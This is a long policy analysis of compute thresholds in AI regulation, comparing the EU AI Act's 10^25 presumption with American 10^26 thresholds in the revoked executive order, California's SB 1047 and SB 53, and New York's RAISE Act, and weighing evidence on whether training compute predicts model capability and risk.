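Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

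Crossing the threshold also affects providers of open-source models, who are exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

Most of the leading companies comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. Others can choose their own methods but must persuade the Commission that these are adequate.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports the same figures in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The two amounts are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The fines are for breaking the rules, and a provider that fulfils its duties can train with as much compute as it likes.

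The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require changes and order a company to withdraw the model. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

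Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything that one provider builds on the same large training run as a single model, so a product launched under a new name in late 2026 may legally be an older model that still has several months to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it is, because that depends on technical details that the company keeps private.

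The system relies heavily on companies' own reports. At present the AI Office has to take the compute figure from the company or reconstruct it. In November 2026, several campaign groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check these figures (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Erben and colleagues suggested requiring two separate estimates, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model and its training data, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

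### How many models are over the line

The experts who drafted the Code of Practice assumed that its safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. That assumption may still be roughly right, but one company can have several models above the threshold, and the number of such models has grown much faster than anyone had reason to expect in 2023.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the threshold. They expected the total computing power used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed projection (3.4-fold) and the past growth of training compute (6.3-fold), with the projection given three times the weight. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in 2027 and 2028.

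The remaining step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Since 2017, most of the compute had consistently gone to models near the size of the largest. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and calculated how many models above each threshold could be trained with the compute.

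| Type of line | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

The number of new models above either fixed compute threshold grows each year, while the number above a threshold that moves with the largest training run stays about the same.

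The forecast is as uncertain as its wide ranges suggest. The 3-to-1 weighting is a judgement, as Kumar and Manning acknowledge, and the forecast assumes that companies will keep dividing their compute as they did before 2024. It counts models worldwide, including Chinese ones that nobody offers in Europe and image generators that may not be general-purpose, but it omits firms that modify someone else's model heavily enough to take on duties themselves. The data came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks notable models and misses many less prominent ones. The number that the Commission has to supervise could therefore be well above or below 165, but a number as small as the Act's drafters had in mind is hard to reconcile with these figures.

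The current number of models above 10^25 operations is uncertain. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 30 publicly available models in April 2025. A year later, the website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) attributed a count of 12 to Epoch AI. The site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) then put the count at more than 30 and described this as more than a doubling.

The 12 cannot be a full count. Epoch AI's database is cumulative, so a total of about 30 could not have fallen to 12 unless Epoch had revised most of its estimates. "More than 30" is possible but looks low, since it would mean that hardly any models had crossed the threshold in a year when spending on training was rising steeply. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months. The true number by December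 was probably well above 30, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count. The Commission's total may also be lower than any database's, because the Commission counts all versions from one training run as a single model.

For the regulator, the exact number of models matters less than how many there are per staff member. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That would be more than two people per model if there were 15 models, but four or five models per person if there were 165.

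### Aiming at the frontier or at a level of ability

Kumar and Manning estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. At that rate, a threshold would have to rise tenfold every 17 to 20 months to keep pace with the largest runs. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, so the equivalent threshold in December 2026 would be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27. Growth varies from year to year (the largest run listed for 2024 was smaller than Gemini Ultra), but over several years a fixed threshold ends up far below the largest runs.

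Erben and colleagues advised the EU to use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They were outside experts, and their study does not represent the Commission's position.

They also set out a framework for adjusting the threshold later. A regulator would first decide which models and risks it wants to cover, how many models it has the staff to assess, and how much cost it is willing to impose on developers. It would then watch for changes that justify raising or lowering the threshold.

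Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach the same ability with less compute. But a model that was alarming when it was new may become less so once people have learned to defend themselves, sometimes with the help of other AI models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. A shortage of staff is another reason to raise it, because even a small reduction in the threshold could cover many more models.

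Erben and colleagues proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering the number of models it covers, recent gains in capability and the evidence on efficiency. The EU could also use a formula to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at one tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's results suggest that a formula would work better than a single correction. About 80 models would probably exceed a new fixed threshold of 10^26 by the end of 2028.

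The framework does not settle what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues list as an unresolved question. A regulator may want to see the newest models first, to learn what is coming, or it may want to cover every model that has reached a certain level of ability. One threshold cannot serve both aims for long. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, the threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^24 to cover every model with that ability. To track the frontier, it would have to rise to at least 6.4 × 10^26, more than 500 times as high.

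The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. Under these definitions, raising the threshold would make the presumption more accurate. But anyone concerned with what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others, has good reason to object, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. This objection is separate from the question of how well compute predicts danger.

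### Pressure to move the line

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts with no such interest, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, also supported revising the threshold and favoured adding a mechanism for rebuttal.

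Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission can do so without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief national governments in September and preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

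According to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026, although experts and governments had asked it to. The same threshold was in place when the formal requests for information went out in August, and it appears to have been unchanged in early December. Uuk's account of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states advise the Commission, covers a review of recent technology and several other subjects but no change to the threshold.

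There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold alone. Companies buy chips and plan training runs long before they release a model, and two reviews a year could change a model's legal status between the plan and the release. Competitors just below the new threshold would also avoid evaluation and security costs that other companies had already paid.

The argument for stability is stronger against lowering the threshold than against raising it, because lowering it imposes duties on companies that had planned to avoid them, while raising it mostly releases companies from duties. The argument is also weaker if the change is predictable. The EU could announce a schedule years ahead, but it would then have to guess how fast the frontier will move. A formula tied to the largest training run would avoid the guess, but it would depend on numbers that companies often keep secret, and a company's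 duties could end because a rival had completed a larger run.

Some critics would object to any number, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would not satisfy them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that the EU abandoned its usual technological neutrality when it chose thresholds with a single dimension.

On balance, the case for revising the threshold is stronger, mainly because the Act's definition of what the threshold should detect has changed but the number has not. But raising the number would also shift the burden of proof from providers to the Commission for every model between the old and new thresholds. Today, the provider of a worrying model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has to show why the model should be left out. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to find that model and justify designating it, using a power it does not appear to have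 used yet.

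## American thresholds at 10^26 operations

American legislators use compute to define which models a law covers, not to presume anything about them. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations takes on certain duties and can't escape them by proving that the model is harmless, just as a defendant in Florida can't defeat a trafficking charge by proving that the drugs were for personal use. These laws have no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal procedure, so the thresholds are irrebuttable.

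This is less harsh than it sounds, because most of the duties are to write, publish and report. A developer can present evidence in its risk assessment that its model is harmless, but it must still write the assessment.

### The first threshold and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on 10^25. It introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies developing a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, the results of adversarial tests and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). They didn't need a licence or have to pass a test.

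The threshold was twice the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest known model of 2023, so the order targeted models that nobody had yet released.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and the White House was worried about biological weapons. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. The later state laws dropped the separate biological threshold. California's current law covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so a model trained only on DNA probably falls outside it, however much compute it took.

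The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

Both training thresholds were provisional. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical definitions and update them regularly, and the thresholds applied until those definitions were written. The order set no penalty but relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A president can revoke an executive order as easily as update it, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed rule.

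### SB 1047 and the price of training

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. If a violation caused death, injury or serious damage, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for the cheapest model covered, and up to 30% for later violations.

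Lawmakers added the cost test to reassure small companies and universities, but in 2024 the compute test already exempted nearly all of them. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, which is more than any university spends on one model.

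The cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. If p is the price of one operation, a model has to exceed both limits, so the effective threshold is whichever of these is larger:

10^26 or $100 million / p

At $2 an hour, $100 million buys only 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 remains the threshold. At $1 an hour it buys 1.44 × 10^26, and at 50 cents 2.88 × 10^26, so the cost test would have raised the threshold automatically as computing became cheaper. That would suit a law meant to follow the frontier, but not one meant to cover a fixed level of ability, because models at that level would fall outside the law just as they became easier to build.

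Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold but much lighter requirements for developers.

### SB 53 and the revenue test

That law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

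All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model that states its intended uses and any restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

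Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally report to the state every three months on risks from using their models internally.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company of that size is about 3%. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a small frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Employees can still sue a small developer that punishes them for speaking up.

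### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047, with a compute threshold of 10^26, a $100 million cost test and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

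The Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-AI rules. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports, which could prompt lawmakers to revise the threshold.

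| Instrument | Second test | Maximum penalty | How the compute figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | None | $10,000 or a year in prison, under an older statute | Secretary of Commerce redefines it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | State agency resets it yearly from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | $1 million per violation | Legislature amends the law after yearly advice |
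| RAISE Act, as amended | Revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Annual reports may prompt an amendment |

### Who escapes through the revenue test

A revenue test separates developers by their ability to pay for compliance. This is reasonable, since a safety team costs much the same whether a company earns $20 million or $20 billion, but revenue is only weakly related to a model's capabilities.

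California's legislature gave its reason for the revenue test in the findings at the start of SB 53, which refer to "smaller companies behind the frontier". A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is not obviously behind the frontier, however little it earns. It must have spent about $100 million on computing, and that money can come from investors. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above the threshold, it would have only the basic duties and face no penalty for neglecting them. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in March does not become "large" until the following January.

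The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law may then be needed.

The compute threshold leaves out many more developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable American models. The Commission could designate such a model individually under the EU's Act. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power and only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

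### Keeping the number up to date

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, told the group that updating was perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names. They expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete by default, and said it could become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time.

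They cited SB 1047 as a warning, saying that its final draft allowed no updating except for inflation. This is true of the $100 million cost test, but a state agency could have reset the compute figure every year from 2027. The agency still could not have extended the bill to a model that cost less than $100 million, even if better training methods had made it dangerous.

Arnold and Bernardo thought legislators resist updating for three reasons: companies want predictable rules, agencies may overreach, and state officials may lack the expertise. Their remedies included regular reviews and a purpose clause limiting what an update may do. SB 53 adopts both. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. The aim is for "frontier model" to mean models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to mean well-resourced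 developers. The department must also prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

But the department can only recommend, and the number stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law. This keeps the department from overreaching, but it is too rigid for a number that may need to change every year or two. The executive order and even SB 1047 were better on this point. A sensible compromise would let the department change the threshold by up to a factor of ten without new legislation, since companies could plan for a limited change.

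Arnold and Bernardo also suggested exempting individual models, such as one that had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. California did not adopt this suggestion, which would have made the threshold rebuttable, at least after release.

### State laws in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's amended Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a third law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It requires outside evaluations, which both California and New York had dropped. California's law appears to be the only one of the three in force, and the state's Attorney General does not seem to have announced a penalty under it. The lack of an announced penalty is weak evidence that companies are complying, because incident reports are exempt from public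 records requests and the state's first summary of them is not due until 2027.

No federal law overrides these Acts. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 the President ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would displace state laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, but according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), that case concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, not a compute threshold.

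The most concrete proposal is a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and give large developers federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would suspend much or all of SB 53. After the November elections, Smith (2026) still expected the patchwork of state laws to continue and treated a federal standard as only a possibility (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

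### A federal framework without a compute threshold

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 because of one model's abilities. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On 2 June, the White House issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations and does not mention training compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which test results make a model a "covered frontier model".

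Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

On paper, the framework selects models by capability, but its full terms are still secret. Officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still listed the choice of models among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

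Officials have also intervened case by case. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both until July. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). That paper calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the political left.

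The legal basis for the export ban is doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the government probably could not have put the models on its list of controlled items, because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to the list. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025, and it applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government had therefore given up a compute threshold that could have covered models like these, and had to find another basis for the ban.

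A capability test measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, and it could catch a small model that hacks unusually well. But a company can't work out a model's score on a secret test before training, the way it can work out the compute. Arnold and Bernardo had recommended using both, with compute as a first filter and capability tests for the models that pass it. The federal order has no such filter, so the NSA will test only the models that developers bring to it or that officials happen to hear about. The NSA's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but is poor at hacking would not qualify.

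## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

The European and American thresholds are both based on the inference that a model trained with more computation is more likely to be dangerous. Australian researchers were able to test the equivalent inference about drug quantities by asking users how much they bought. Nobody has done the same for compute, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models to check the thresholds against. Most of the evidence is about the narrower question of whether compute predicts what a model can do.

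### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute in 2024, starting from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's "loss" changes with training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a text. When researchers trained models of many sizes, they found that loss fell predictably as compute rose. Models with a lower loss also tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it, and its mistakes matter more because more people rely on it.

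The argument links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, and Heim and Koessler accept that all three links are imperfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well others can defend themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be perfect, and that compute affects risk in no other way. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Whatever the real figures, errors build up along such a chain, as they do when one legal presumption rests on another.

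They still preferred compute to more accurate measures, mainly because it is available early and hard to fake. A cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its training data. A developer trying to avoid regulation might adjust its model's score on a particular benchmark, but with the same training methods, using less compute produces a weaker model.

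Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the $70 million run would cost about $9 million a little over six years later.

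Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a fuller risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises regulators against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and 40 exceed the compute threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If regulators presumed that every model above the threshold was dangerous, they would be right only 20% of the time, far below the "more likely than not" standard that American courts require of a criminal presumption. The threshold works well as a filter, though, because regulators find 8 of the 10 dangerous models by testing 40 models instead of 1,000. The 32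 harmless models above the threshold are tested unnecessarily, but the two dangerous models below it are a much bigger problem because nobody examines them.

The alternative is to measure danger directly, as Governor Newsom suggested when he vetoed SB 1047. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that regulators would then need expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups far more than OpenAI or Google.

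### Hooker's case against the thresholds

Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds in their existing form were likely to fail. She led a research lab at Cohere, which sells language models and so had a commercial interest in the rules, but much of her evidence came from public data.

Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is loose and keeps changing. Developers can get more from the same compute with cleaner data, better training methods or a new model design. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

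These comparisons exaggerate the point somewhat because they count parameters, not compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama took 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon therefore had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. It still performed worse than Llama, which was released seven months later.

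Hooker also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorised private data, but both problems occur in models far below the thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of her case written for policymakers, contrasts compute thresholds with the threshold for low birth weight, which doctors can defend with good evidence of harm.

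Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold need not mark the point where danger begins. Transformer proposes setting it just above the models people already know, testing every model that exceeds it, and raising it if the tests find nothing alarming. This is a good answer, but it justifies only a threshold that is updated. The EU's threshold is still 10^25 operations, although people have been using models above that level since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

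Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several other measures. The index is the better part of this proposal, because a percentile depends on how many unimportant models people release. The top 1% of 1,000 models is 10 models, but if hobbyists add 9,000 small ones, it becomes 100, even though nothing has changed at the frontier.

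### Compute as a cost

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, raised an economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, which works fairly well because banks want to grow. But compute is an expense, so developers would try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters.

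He thought this left regulators with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon build equally capable models below it. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 suggests he was right about that.

The best reply to Ball's objection is that developers have usually spent their savings on larger models, as Erben and colleagues observe. The newest models therefore still tend to cross the threshold, so it can still work as a filter for catching new abilities when they first appear, but not as a way to cover every model with a given ability. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the abilities of leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run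 on a personal computer.

### The link after 2024

Heim and Koessler expected that if training compute stopped tracking risk, the change would be gradual. In September 2024, within months of their paper, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Until then, developers had spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, one kind of later training took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, later training took about 20% of the total.

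Heim and his co-authors write in that study that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities "has weakened". They admit that they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. They also report that compute only weakly predicts a model's average score across many tests and is unreliable for any single task. This matters for safety because a regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons cares about particular abilities, not the average.

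A model can get much better at school mathematics with little extra training compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of word problems. Researchers then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by training it on well-chosen artificial examples, which added only about 2% to its compute. Erben and colleagues caution that such small models seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones.

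The scaling laws still hold, however. The blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. The training methods hardly changed, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of compute, and benchmark scores rose as compute increased. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend predicted.

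But OpenAI then found a way to improve its models with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stages after pre-training. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

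These are outside estimates and count only the final training run. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary and thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, ranking OpenAI's models by training compute in late 2025 would have put an older model above its successor. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* had warned that regulators who relied on pre-training would no longer be able to forecast new capabilities from a developer's inputs.

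### Computation at the time of use

A model can also do better if it uses more computation while answering, either to reason at greater length or to produce many answers and choose the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, in the best cases, match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26.

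Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice all leave out the compute used when a model runs. California's and New York's laws also define frontier models by training compute. Ansari suggests, using hypothetical figures, that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match the ability of one trained with 10^26 if it reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts.

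The extra computation can be surprisingly cheap for someone who needs only one answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 operations. A user then has it make 100 attempts at one problem, writing 100,000 tokens each time. At two operations per parameter per token, this costs

2 × (2 × 10^10) × 100 × 100,000 = 4 × 10^17 operations

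An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed would need about 21 minutes. Whether 100 attempts can make up for having only a hundredth of the training depends on the task. They help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't. They help less with a biological design that someone has to test in a laboratory.

Transformer suggests that lawmakers could count this computation too, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The second idea is better because a developer can't know before release how much computation its customers will use, and the total would mostly measure how popular a model is.

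### Two models on the wrong side of the line

Errors are easiest to identify under the EU's AI Act, because it presumes high capability, which is easier to check than danger. Its threshold clearly missed DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests when it came out. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model on about 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If later training made up 20% of the total, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold.

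Llama 3.1 405B is now an example of the opposite error. It was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold, and was among the best models available in July 2024. By late 2026 it is far behind the best models, but the Act still presumes that it matches them.

Hooker found that the American executive order may have been over-inclusive in a different way. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times the training compute set by the order's special threshold for biological models, but did not seem clearly riskier than earlier models. The order would also have missed Galactica, a science model that could work with biological sequences. By the usual formula, Galactica took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, three times the biological threshold. But biological sequences were not its main training data, so only the general threshold of 10^26 would have applied.

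These cases show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often, because critics choose examples that suit their argument. The cases also don't show that DeepSeek-R1 was dangerous, because if o1 was safe, a model that matched it may have been safe too.

### Regulating developers instead

A year after his newsletter article, Ball wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025). The paper proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. The duties might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected this to cover between five and ten American companies.

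They accept that the law often has to use proxies, but they think training compute is becoming a bad one. No research had found that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to be catastrophic, and o1-mini and o3-mini were probably below that line. Within a few months, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and programming. A test based on company spending would cover OpenAI and therefore both models, however little compute each one took. The company's duties could also extend beyond the models themselves, to protecting secret training methods or watching for sabotage by employees.

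OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew with the company's activity even when the size of its final training run did not. Epoch AI puts that spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet OpenAI's 2025 flagship model used less training compute than its predecessor.

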